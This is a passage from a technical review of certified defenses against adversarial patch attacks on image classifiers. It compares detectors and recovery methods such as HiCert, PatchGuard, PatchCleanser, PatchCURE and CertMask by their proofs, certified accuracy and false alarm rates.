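The proof has one more step than the proof for one-mask agreement. Suppose x has a certificate and an attacker adds a patch to it, producing an image x′ that the model mislabels. Some mask M hides the whole patch, so x′_M and x_M are the same image and get the same label with the same confidence. If that label is the correct label y, it differs from the model's label for x′, which triggers an alarm. If it is not y, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below τ, which also triggers an alarm.

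In the earlier speed limit sign example, the attacker puts the patch under a mask that makes the model read 50 as 100. If the model read that masked copy as 100 with a confidence of only 0.6 before the attack, the confidence is still 0.6 afterward, because the mask covers the patch. With τ at 0.8, that confidence is below the threshold, so HiCert raises an alarm.

The method fails when a mask makes the model predict the wrong class with high confidence. In one ImageNet photograph, hiding the dial of a combination lock makes the model predict "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95. In another, hiding a flag changes the prediction from "flagpole" to "church", with a confidence of 0.96. The method does not certify either image, even with a threshold of 0.9.

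The certificate can cover a clean image even if the model mislabels it. The proof also applies to a patch that changes no pixels, so any mislabeled image that is certified must trigger an alarm even without an attack. At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies about two thirds of the mislabeled images, whereas one-mask agreement certifies almost none.

### What the added certificates cost

At τ = 0 the confidence test never applies, and HiCert is the same as one-mask agreement. At τ = 1 the test always applies, because the model's confidence never reaches 1, and HiCert becomes the trivial detector. The table gives the ImageNet results for 32-pixel patches, which cover about 2% of the image. The silent share is the fraction of clean images that raise no alarm, and silent accuracy is the fraction of those that the model labels correctly.

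| τ | Certified accuracy | Correct, certified and silent | False alarm rate | Silent share | Silent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-mask agreement) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 75.9% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% | 65.1% | 94.3% |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 30.9% | 59.7% | 95.5% |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 51.5% | 37.6% | 53.3% | 96.6% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% | 43.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% | 13.9% | 98.6% |
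| 1 (always an alarm) | 82.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | – |

As certified accuracy rises, the share of images that are correct, certified and silent necessarily falls. If HiCert is silent on a correctly labeled image, every masked copy has the true label, so one-mask agreement had already certified that image. Any correctly labeled image that only HiCert certifies must therefore have at least one mislabeled copy. Because that copy's label differs from the full image's, the image raises an alarm even without a patch, as it would under one-mask agreement.

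At τ = 0.8, the added certificates cover 12.7% of all images, but the system cannot use any of these images without a check. Another 26.9% of images, which one-mask agreement had certified and passed, now raise false alarms.

The added certificates are still useful if a person or backup system handles every alarm properly, because no patch in the scenes they cover can both turn off the alarm and cause a wrong label.

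But as τ rises, each added point of certified accuracy comes with a much larger loss of usable images. Raising τ from 0 to 0.5 adds 8.6 points of certified accuracy and loses 7.9 points of usable images, which many systems might accept, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.4 points and loses 28.7. Zhou and colleagues present HiCert as shrinking the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 points, from 9.1 for ViP. They get that figure at τ = 0.9, where the detector raises an alarm on five of every six correctly labeled images. The trivial detector would have shrunk the gap to zero.

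PatchGuard++ uses the same kind of threshold in the opposite direction, ignoring a differing prediction on a masked copy if its confidence is below the threshold. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on the same model at τ = 0.8, it had a false alarm rate of 0.7% and certified 42.4% of the images. These are exactly the correctly labeled images on which HiCert raises no alarm. On another 39.6% of the images, also correctly labeled, HiCert gives a certificate but raises an alarm, while PatchGuard++ does neither.

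### The argument for more alarms

Zhou and colleagues defend HiCert against the objection that it raises too many alarms. They argue that safety-critical systems often tolerate false alarms, citing earthquake warnings and precautionary maintenance at nuclear plants. They also argue that the labels HiCert passes without an alarm are more reliable. At τ = 0.8, silent accuracy is 97.5%, compared with 91.3% for one-mask agreement, and the share of mislabeled clean images that pass without an alarm falls from 37.9% to 6.1%.

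Those figures are for images without patches, and a much simpler method achieves similar ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 ImageNet classifiers, mostly by letting each one decline to answer when its confidence was low. One vision transformer answered 47% of images with 99% accuracy, or 80% with 95% accuracy. It was larger than the model behind HiCert, so the comparison is rough, but it needed one run per image instead of 37. This method doesn't protect against patches, because an attacker can make a model very confident in a wrong answer, as the toaster sticker did. Requiring confidence therefore does improve silent accuracy, but that improvement is little evidence of whether the masks and the proof are worth using.

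Tests with actual attacks give more direct evidence about patches. Zhou and colleagues took 500 images from each of three datasets and attacked them with patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide. For each image and patch size, the attack started from 80 random points and took 150 gradient steps from each. They checked the detectors after every step and counted a defense as beaten if a wrong label went undetected even once. In the ImageNet comparison they highlight, HiCert at τ = 0.8 withstood the attack on 94% of the images, compared with 67.2% for one-mask agreement. HiCert stayed above 80% for every dataset and patch size.

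The attack used only the classifier's gradients and did not account for the detectors. An adaptive attack would also push every masked copy toward the same wrong label with high confidence. This omission matters less than usual for HiCert on ImageNet, because its proof covers 93.8% of the images, including mislabeled ones, against 32-pixel patches, and no attack within that size bound can succeed on them. One-mask agreement can't do much worse than its measured result either, since its certificates cover 69.3% of the images.

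The more serious problem is that the measure doesn't penalize alarms on clean images. A defense succeeds whenever it raises an alarm on every wrong label the attack produces, so a detector that flags every image would score 100%. The measure also counts wrong labels that the model would have given without a patch. One-mask agreement lets such a label through without an alarm on 6.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 1.1% for HiCert at τ = 0.8, so part of HiCert's lead comes from catching the model's ordinary mistakes.

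### Larger patches

HiCert seems to cope well with larger patches. With 16-pixel patches and τ = 0.8, its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 82.1%, compared with 71.7% for one-mask agreement. When the patches grow to 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, HiCert keeps more than 90% of its certified accuracy, which leaves it at roughly 74% or higher. One-mask agreement keeps only 65.6% of its certified accuracy and falls to roughly 47%.

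Zhou and colleagues do not give the false alarm rates for this comparison, but we can infer them from their PatchGuard++ results, because at the same threshold PatchGuard++ certifies exactly the correctly labeled images that HiCert passes. That share falls from 45.1% with 16-pixel patches to about 22% with 112-pixel ones, so HiCert's false alarm rate must rise from about 45% to about 74%. Larger masks lower the model's confidence, and HiCert raises an alarm when confidence is low, so its certified accuracy hardly changes while the detector becomes much less useful.

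Changing the number of patches also affects false alarms more than certified accuracy. In a smaller test with patches covering 1% of the image in total, splitting one square patch into two lowered certified accuracy only from 82.0% to 80.2% but raised the false alarm rate from 47.1% to 61.2%. Reducing the number of masks from 36 to four had a smaller effect, raising the false alarm rate by about 5 points.

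A defender willing to accept alarms on half of all images could instead guard against much larger patches. When Huang and colleagues ran their fine-tuned PatchCensor with masks for patches covering 25% of the image, it raised no alarm on 48.2% of ImageNet images, slightly more than HiCert at τ = 0.8 with masks for 2% patches. PatchCensor protects fewer images at this setting, with a certified accuracy of 45.6%, but the patches it covers are more than ten times as large.

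### When attacks are rare

Whether a false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the ImageNet results apply to a system that checks a million images, and an attacker has put a harmful patch in 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The table counts every alarm on an image without a patch, including alarms on images that the model mislabels. The last column favors the detector by assuming that it flags all 1,000 attacked images.

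| Detector | Alarms on images without a patch | Attacked images certain to raise an alarm | Alarms caused by an attack, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-mask agreement | 241,000 | 693 | 1 in 240 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 349,000 | 816 | 1 in 350 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 565,000 | 938 | 1 in 570 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 860,000 | 975 | 1 in 860 |

The chance that an image contains an attack is one in 1,000 before the detector runs and at most one in 860 after an alarm from HiCert at τ = 0.9, so the operator learns almost nothing from the alarm. Moving from one-mask agreement to HiCert at τ = 0.8 guarantees detection of 245 more attacks but adds about 325,000 alarms, or about 1,300 for each extra attack. If preventing attacks were the only benefit, the move would be worthwhile only if missing an attack were more than 1,300 times as bad as handling an alarm. If attacks were ten times rarer, the ratio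 would be 13,000.

Some of the extra alarms catch ordinary errors. On images without a patch, one-mask agreement lets through about 66,000 wrong labels, and HiCert at τ = 0.8 lets through about 11,000. These errors far outnumber the attacks that get through at this attack rate, which are at most 307 and 62, respectively. A system's designer may well want to catch these errors, but should then compare HiCert with the plain confidence threshold that Galil and colleagues tested.

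The guarantees in the table also assume that the attacker chooses scenes at random. An attacker who can run the detector would look for scenes without a certificate. HiCert leaves 6.2% of ImageNet images uncertified at τ = 0.8, compared with 30.7% under one-mask agreement. This is probably the best argument for HiCert, especially when the attacker has only a few scenes to choose from, such as the signs along one road.

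On German traffic signs, the published certified accuracies imply that one-mask agreement raises a false alarm on about 24% of the signs the model classifies correctly, and HiCert at τ = 0.8 on about 45%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a driving assistant could ask the human driver to take over when a check fails. A driver who got that request at nearly every second sign would soon ignore it or switch the assistant off. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several pictures of the same item before deciding, since HiCert often treats very similar images differently. This would reduce alarms, but if one picture without an alarm is enough to accept the item, the attacker also gets several chances.

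Detectors without proofs can have much lower false alarm rates. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes one for robot arms that detected 97.8% and 93.8% of attacked observations on two models, with average false alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. Its designers set the threshold without using any attacks, by putting patches of random noise on clean training images and keeping the alarm rate on the patched images below 5%. A robot's workspace varies far less than ImageNet does, and the detection rates are not guaranteed to hold against a new attack. Even a false alarm rate of 1.7% would mean 17,000 false alarms in a million clean images.

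The same choice arises with certified detectors for other attacks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a detector that provably refuses every harmful input made by changing the whole image within a small limit, but also refuses some clean inputs. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that raises an alarm only when it can certify that an input is adversarial, but misses some attacks. Which is better depends on whether a missed attack or a false alarm does more harm.

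### Numbers that make detectors comparable

Much of the confusion arises because only some papers count alarms on clean images as errors. By the definition McCoyd and colleagues and Xiang and Mittal use, which counts them, HiCert's certified accuracy at τ = 0.8 would be 42.4% instead of 82.0%, and one-mask agreement would have the highest, at 69.3%. Zhou and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 82.5% for every detector on the same model, including one that raises an alarm on most images. They state their definition and note that others differ, but a reader who sees only "82.5% clean, 82.4% certified" would think HiCert was a nearly perfect defense.

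Research on selective classification, which studies models that may decline to answer, uses a better evaluation method. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) evaluate such models by coverage, the share of inputs they answer, together with accuracy on those inputs. For a patch detector, these are the share of images that raise no alarm and the accuracy on those images. They compare each model with an ideal one that declines only the inputs it would get wrong. With a clean accuracy of 82.5%, the ideal detector would pass 82.5% of clean images with no errors, whereas HiCert at τ = 0.8 passes 43.5%, with errors on 2.5% of them.

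A paper on certified detection should therefore report four numbers for each patch size and threshold: clean accuracy with alarms ignored, the silent share, silent accuracy, and certified accuracy split into images that are silent when clean and images that are not. The false alarm rate follows from the first three, since

false alarm rate = 1 − (silent share × silent accuracy) / clean accuracy

For HiCert at τ = 0.8 this gives 1 − (0.435 × 0.975)/0.825, or 48.6%. If the paper also reports attacks, it should give both the false alarm rate and the share of images on which a patch caused a wrong label without an alarm, side by side and at the same threshold.

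Results at a single threshold are not enough to compare models, because the same threshold can produce different false alarm rates. With 16-pixel patches and τ = 0.8, the published figures imply that HiCert has a false alarm rate of about 45% on the masked autoencoder but only 24% on a standard vision transformer, whose certified accuracy is four points lower. Plotting a curve over many thresholds avoids this problem, as Xiang and colleagues did for Minority Reports on ImageNet with a small set of masks. Certified accuracy reached 74.3% at one end of the curve and was about 60% where clean accuracy was about 84%.

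## Certified recovery by voting and double masking

An alarm alerts the operator but leaves the image without a label. In a car with no driver to take over, an attacker could do harm by triggering the alarm repeatedly. Certified recovery is a stronger guarantee. For a certified image, the system returns the correct label for every patched version within the size bound. Recovery systems never raise an alarm, so their clean accuracy doesn't depend on how alarms are counted.

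A covering mask set ensures that at least one masked copy is free of the patch, but the system must then determine which copy to use. The earliest certified defense avoided this problem by calculating how any patch could affect the network.

### Bounding the effect of every patch

Chiang and colleagues start with one patch position. Pixels outside the patch keep their exact values. Each pixel inside it gets the whole interval from 0 to 1, because the attacker may choose any value. The method then works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit can reach. For a layer that computes Wz + b from inputs between l and u, the new limits are

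W(u + l)/2 + b ± |W|(u − l)/2

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The part before the ± is the layer's output when every input sits in the middle of its interval. The part after it is the farthest the output can move if every input shifts in the worst direction. Between such layers, networks usually apply a function that never decreases, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and the method simply applies it to both limits.

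A patch position is safe if, at the last layer, the lowest possible score for the true label is above the highest possible score for every other label. The image is certified if this holds at every position. A 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image.

The limits are always valid but usually far too wide. Suppose one unit computes x from a pixel and another computes 1 − x. Their sum is always 1, but the interval method gives each unit a range of 0 to 1 and their sum a range of 0 to 2. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, so an ordinary network would get almost no certificates. Chiang and colleagues therefore used the worst-case scores in the training objective to keep the intervals narrow.

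For the largest CIFAR-10 network, calculating intervals for every position at each training step would have taken almost 15 days. Chiang and colleagues sampled a few positions instead, which cut the time to about 15 hours, and checked all positions only when issuing certificates. That network reached the clean accuracy of 47.8% and certified accuracy of 30.3% mentioned earlier. With ordinary training, the same architecture labels about 89% of the images correctly, so certified training reduced its clean accuracy by almost half.

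On ImageNet, a 32-pixel patch has 37,249 positions, and the networks are much deeper, so the intervals widen over more layers. Chiang and colleagues called their defense "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

### Votes from strips of the image

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, made the calculation much simpler by ensuring that the patch can affect only some of the predictions. Their classifier labels the image from a single vertical strip, b pixels wide, with every pixel outside it replaced by a special "no data" value. It repeats this with the strip starting at each horizontal pixel position. Strips that run off the right edge continue at the left, so an image w pixels wide produces w votes. The label with the most votes wins.

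A strip works like the receptive fields in PatchGuard++, so a patch p pixels wide overlaps at most p + b − 1 strips and can change at most that many votes. Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to a rival, which shrinks the lead by two. If n₁ is the winner's count on the clean image and n₂ the runner-up's, no patch can change the result as long as

n₁ − n₂ > 2(p + b − 1)

If the two sides are equal, the result depends on how the system breaks ties. On a CIFAR-10 image with a 5-pixel patch and 4-pixel strips, the patch can reach 8 of the 32 votes, so the lead must be more than 16. A result of 25 to 7 is safe, for example. The formula doesn't depend on the patch's height, so the same certificate covers a patch as tall as the image.

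The method's name, de-randomized smoothing, refers to earlier defenses against attackers who can change scattered pixels. Those defenses also use voting, but each vote is based on a random selection of pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from a 784-pixel image, so the defender can only sample the votes, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. With strips, the defender can count every vote, which makes the guarantee exact.

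On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, Levine and Feizi reached a certified accuracy of 57.6% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%, after about 2.5 hours of training. Interval bounds still gave a higher certified accuracy on the simpler MNIST digits, at 60.4% compared with 52.4%. On ImageNet with 42 × 42 patches, voting certified only 13.9% of images, and clean accuracy was 44.6%. A narrow strip often contains too little of an object to identify it among 1,000 classes. Later versions used vision transformers, which are more accurate when parts of an image are missing. One such version, ECViT, certified 41.7% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image.

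### Discarding the strongest evidence

Voting gives a strip that clearly shows a dog's face the same weight as one that shows a bit of fur. PatchGuard, which Xiang and Mittal developed with two colleagues before PatchGuard++, takes the strength of the evidence into account. It uses BagNet-17, a relative of BagNet-33 with receptive fields of 17 × 17 pixels, to compute a score for every class from each feature.

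An ordinary network averages such scores, so a few very large ones can outweigh the rest. In a test on ResNet-50, patches covering 3% of the image raised the share of features that pointed to a wrong class from 60% to 84%, which was enough to make 99.9% of the final labels wrong.

PatchGuard limits this influence separately for each class. It sets negative scores to zero, then finds the window of features with the highest total score for the class. The window is as large as the area that one patch can alter. PatchGuard discards that window and adds up the remaining scores, then predicts the class with the highest sum.

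The attacker's problem is that raising a wrong class's score makes PatchGuard discard more of it. Let t be the wrong class's total outside the patched window, which the attacker cannot change, and let e be the total that the attacker creates inside it. PatchGuard discards the window with the highest total, e′, so e′ is at least e. The wrong class is left with

t + e − e′ ≤ t

Therefore, no patch at that position can raise the wrong class's score above t. The true class may lose more, because the attacker can reduce its scores inside the patch to zero and PatchGuard then discards its highest-scoring window elsewhere. PatchGuard certifies the image if, for every position of the patch, the true class still beats every wrong class after both losses.

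With 2% patches on ImageNet, PatchGuard with BagNet had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. Xiang and Mittal also applied the discarding rule to a strip classifier, which certified 15.7% of the images, compared with 14.0% for plain voting. Most of the gain on ImageNet therefore came from BagNet's features. On CIFAR-10, the strip classifier did better than BagNet, certifying 57.7% of the images compared with 47.3%.

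### Two rounds of masks

Strips and small squares keep the patch away from most predictions, but they also keep most of the object out of each prediction. PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, avoids this by returning to masked copies, in which the classifier sees nearly the whole image. A majority vote among these copies would not be safe, because the attacker may control the labels of all but one. PatchCleanser therefore tests the minority labels with a second round of masks:

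1. Classify every copy of the input with one mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority. Add every mask in the set to it in turn, as a second mask, and classify the results. If they all get the same label as the copy with one mask, return that label.
3. If no minority copy passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the classifier label 34 of the 36 masked copies "cat" and one "fox". The classifier labels the last copy, in which the mask hides the patch, "dog". The second round rejects "fox" because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the label to "dog". The "dog" copy contains none of the patch, so it should keep its label under every second mask, and PatchCleanser returns "dog" even though it had only one vote out of 36.

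The certificate depends on two-mask correctness. A clean image x with true label y meets this condition if the classifier outputs y for every copy of x with one or two masks from a covering set. PatchCleanser then returns y for every version of x with a patch within the size bound.

For the proof, take any patched version of x and let M be a mask that hides the whole patch. Every copy of the patched image that includes M, with or without a second mask, is identical to the corresponding copy of x, so the classifier labels it y. PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

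- If all copies agree in the first round, they agree on y, because the copy with mask M is among them.
- If a minority copy passes the second round, all its doubly masked versions have the same label. One of them includes M and has the label y, so the label it returns is y.
- Suppose PatchCleanser returns the majority label and that label is wrong. The copy with mask M has the label y, so it was in the minority. All its doubly masked versions include M and have the label y as well, so it would have passed the second round, and PatchCleanser would never have reached the majority label.

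The argument works for any classifier and doesn't depend on how many copies the attacker controls.

Checking two-mask correctness with 36 masks takes 666 runs of the model, one for each single mask and one for each of the 36 × 35/2 = 630 unordered pairs. All of these runs are needed only when measuring certified accuracy on labeled test images. In use, an image takes 36 runs if the masked copies agree, and each copy that disagrees with the majority adds up to 35 more. An attacker can therefore slow PatchCleanser down by causing disagreement, even on an image where the attack can't change the label.

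On ImageNet with 2% patches and a vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 83.9%, less than one point below the same model without a defense. Certified accuracy was 62.1%, more than twice PatchGuard's, but fell to 46.1% for 64 × 64 pixel patches and 20.5% for 112 × 112 pixel patches, which cover a quarter of the image.

The theorem requires only that the masks cover every allowed patch, so a defender can guard against other shapes by changing the masks. Six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle that takes up at most 1% of the image. Certified accuracy with these masks was 49.8% on 500 images, compared with 68.2% for squares of the same area. To guard against two separate patches, the defender uses pairs of squares as masks, and the certificate must hold with up to four squares hidden at once. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared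 with 63.2% for one patch of 2%.

### Paying for the second round

PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per image in these tests, too slow for most live video. PatchCURE speeds it up by masking features partway through the network instead of pixels at the start. The layers before the masking step run once per image, and only the later layers run for every mask.

Masking features works only if the patch has not yet affected all of them. In a standard vision transformer, attention can spread the patch's effect to every token in the first layer. PatchCURE therefore restricts attention in the early layers to small groups of tokens, such as a single column. A 32-pixel patch touches at most three of the 14 columns, and this restriction keeps its effect within those three until masking begins. Double masking then hides columns of features, and its proof still applies unchanged.

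The depth in the network at which masking is applied determines the trade-off between speed and accuracy. *PatchCURE* reports the following results on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image, all measured on the same graphics card.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
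| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.3 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| PatchCleanser, most accurate setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 6 of 12 | 81.8% | 47.4% | 34 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 12 of 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 |

The most useful result is in the last row, where PatchCURE applies the masks after the final layer. Each masked run then repeats only an averaging step and a simple classifier, so PatchCURE is almost as fast as the undefended transformer. It certifies 21 percentage points more of the images than PatchGuard, which runs at about the same speed.

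PatchCURE's intermediate settings are less convincing. PatchCURE presents them as a way to move smoothly between fast and accurate defenses, but moving the masks to an earlier layer loses most of the speed and gains a few points of accuracy. With attention limited to pairs of columns, masking after layer 6 instead of layer 12 raised clean accuracy from 78.3% to 81.8% and certified accuracy from 44.2% to 47.4%, but cut speed from 190 to 34 images per second. One slower PatchCURE setting certified 53.7% of the images at 8.3 images per second, and PatchCleanser's fast setting beat it on both certified accuracy and speed.

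### Can one round be enough?

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the second round of masking. CertMask hides each possible patch with at least k different masks, rather than at least one, so that several masked copies of the image are free of the patch.

The coverage argument follows the center of the patch. A mask M pixels wide hides a patch p pixels wide whenever the patch's center falls within a stretch of M − p pixels in the middle of the mask. If the defender spaces the masks so that m of these stretches overlap at every point along one axis and n along the other, at least k = m × n masks hide any patch. For an image L pixels wide and high, this takes

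⌈mL/(M − p)⌉ × ⌈nL/(M − p)⌉

masks. CertMask then classifies one copy per mask. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask reaches a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet with 2% patches, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. They also describe its computation as proportional to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number. But CertMask uses more masks. The 75.5% result used 48-pixel masks with m = 3 and n = 2, so by the formula a 224-pixel image needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 runs. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs when the copies agree and at most 666 otherwise. The comparison is fairer with masks of equal size. PatchCleanser would then need 144 masks, and checking all their pairs would take more than 10,000 runs, although an image on which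 the copies agree would still need only 144. Lyu and colleagues give no running times.

More seriously, the guarantee doesn't follow from the four theorems that Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in an extended version of *CertMask*. The theorems show how many masks it takes to hide every patch k times, but not that the vote then returns the right label. It is easy to construct a case in which it doesn't. Suppose k is six, and exactly six copies hide the patch and are classified as "dog", while the attacker makes nearly all the others come out as "cat". If one more copy is classified as "dog", that label gets seven votes, the rule for exactly k votes no longer applies, and CertMask returns "cat". This may happen without any effort by the attacker, because a mask that hides all but the edge of the patch will often restore the correct label.

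The published numbers also look more like detection rates than recovery rates. When Lyu and colleagues raised k from 1 to 6 with 3% patches, certified accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.0%, although more copies without the patch should make a vote more reliable. A drop is expected if an image counted as certified whenever all its clean masked copies kept the correct label, since more masks mean more chances for a mistake. That condition is enough to guarantee an alarm, and the 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for a detector on the same type of model. Until someone proves that the voting rule works, PatchCleanser's lower figure is safer to rely on.

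### Training on masked traffic signs

Two-mask correctness depends heavily on what the masks hide. In most ImageNet photographs, a dog remains recognizable with two squares missing, but two speed limit signs may differ by only one digit. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, a small convolutional network labeled 97.9% of the signs correctly, but PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7%. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 99.2% and 4.8%.

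Of the 36 masks, each one at the border caused the small network to mislabel about 3% of the signs, whereas each of the four at the center caused errors on 50% to 59%. A single wrong label among the 666 is enough to lose the certificate, so these four masks alone ruled out most of the images. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test received a certificate.

To remedy this, the researchers trained the networks on images like those they would receive during the defense, covering every training image with a random pair of PatchCleanser's masks. In half of the cases, they drew one mask from the 16 nearest the center, so that the networks trained more on the hardest positions. They left PatchCleanser unchanged, so its proof still applies.

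| | Small network, ordinary training | Small network, masked training | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy with PatchCleanser | 93.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 1.7% | 53.5% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, no defense | 76.1% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy under attack, with PatchCleanser | 72.8% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

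With ordinary training, PatchCleanser made the networks slightly less accurate under attack than they were without it. A defender who added it to an already trained traffic-sign classifier would have to run the classifier hundreds of extra times and would get less accurate results.

The rise in certified accuracy is very large, but the comparison may overstate the benefit of masked training. PatchCleanser also trained its classifiers on images partly hidden by randomly placed squares, a technique called Cutout. The traffic-sign study's baseline omitted Cutout, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain Cutout would have achieved and how much requires the defense's own masks. On ImageNet, a more elaborate version called Greedy Cutout reached a certified accuracy of 64.9%, a few points above the original PatchCleanser.

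The researchers also tested only 2,000 of the 12,630 available images and trained each network only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. All patches were digital. The attack placed each patch at a random position and optimized it against the network without PatchCleanser, so the 85.7% is optimistic. An attacker who took the defense into account and searched for the best position could lower it, though no patch within the size bound could bring it below the certified 60.0% on these images.

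## Why correcting a patched image is harder than detecting it

PatchCleanser usually certifies fewer images than a detector built on a similar model. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested PatchCleanser and PatchCensor on the same images, fine-tuning the same pretrained vision transformer separately for each defense. The table gives certified accuracy. On ImageNet, both defenses labeled about 82% of clean images correctly when alarms are ignored.

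| Images | Patch size | PatchCensor (alarm) | PatchCleanser (correct label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 66.2% | 61.9% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 66.2% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 61.0% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 90.2% | 88.7% |

Certified detection requires the model to classify the image correctly with any one region masked, whereas PatchCleanser's certified correction requires this with any two regions masked. The two masks can be identical, so the condition for correction includes the condition for detection. With a fixed model and mask set, every image certified for correction is therefore also certified for detection.

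A correction method can still have a higher published certified rate than a detector if their models differ. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser certified 79.4% of images and the detector 72.3%, probably because PatchCleanser's training included partly hidden images, whereas the detector's network had only ordinary fine-tuning.

### Correcting one patch, detecting two

To correct a single patch, PatchCleanser requires the model to give the true label to every copy of the image with one or two masks. The same condition certifies a detector against two patches. This detector applies every pair of masks in turn, and one pair will hide both patches. The alarm rule and the proof are the same as for detecting one patch.

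For masking defenses, then, correcting one patch is as hard as detecting two. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a general version of this for attacks whose strength is a distance, such as small changes to the whole image. Take a detector that either returns a label or raises an alarm. It is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it returns the true label y for x itself, and returns either y or an alarm for every input within ε of x. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that is right for every input within ε/2 of x:

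1. Run the detector on the input. If it is silent, return its label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 of this one until the detector is silent on one of them, and return that label.

The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of the input and the detector raises no alarm on x. By the triangle inequality, any point the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. Within that distance, the detector can only return y or raise an alarm, so if it raises no alarm, it returns y.

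Tramèr leaves patches out of his analysis because the size of a patch does not obey the triangle inequality. If someone changes a 32-pixel square in the top left corner of an image and then another in the bottom right, each step is a 32-pixel patch, but the smallest square containing both changes is the whole image.

We can adapt the proof by counting patches instead of measuring them. Let the distance between two images be the smallest number of patches within the size bound that turns one into the other. Undoing a change takes as many patches as making it, and applying *a* patches and then *b* more changes an image by at most *a* + *b* patches. This distance therefore satisfies the triangle inequality, and the theorem applies with ε = 2. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same idea by writing U(x) for the set of images an attacker can make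 from x and U²(x) for the set that two attacks in a row can make. For patches, U²(x) is the set of images made by adding up to two patches to x.

Suppose a detector is silent on a clean image x, returns its true label y, and has a certificate for x against two patches. An attacker adds one patch to x, producing z. If the detector is silent on z, it returns y. Otherwise, the defender searches every image that differs from z by one patch for one on which the detector is silent. The search will find at least one, because a single patch can restore the original pixels and recover x. Every other candidate differs from x by at most two patches, so the certificate guarantees that if the detector is silent on it, the label is again y.

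An exhaustive search is infeasible because a 32-by-32-pixel patch has about 10^7,398 possible contents at every position. On an image with a detection certificate, any answer that a partial search, such as gradient descent, found without triggering an alert would be correct, but the search might not find one. PatchCleanser avoids the search by covering regions instead of guessing what belongs in them.

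Tramèr compares the search to decoding in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. Two flipped bits cannot turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. After a single flip, the original codeword is still the nearest, so the receiver can correct one error. But the receiver has to choose between correcting one error and detecting two. Correcting 011 to 111 is a mistake if the sender sent 000 and two bits flipped, and a receiver who only detected errors would have noticed the problem. A defender faces the same choice. The corrected label is safe against one patch, but with two patches it may be wrong where the detector would have raised an alarm.

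### What a strong detection claim implies

Tramèr uses the theorem mainly as a plausibility check. Of 14 published detectors for changes to the whole image, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The results for one CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against attacks under which the best existing classifier reached only 30%. The implied classifier would be too slow to be practical, but Tramèr argues that this hardly makes it more believable, because researchers know of no way to gain that much robustness through extra computation.

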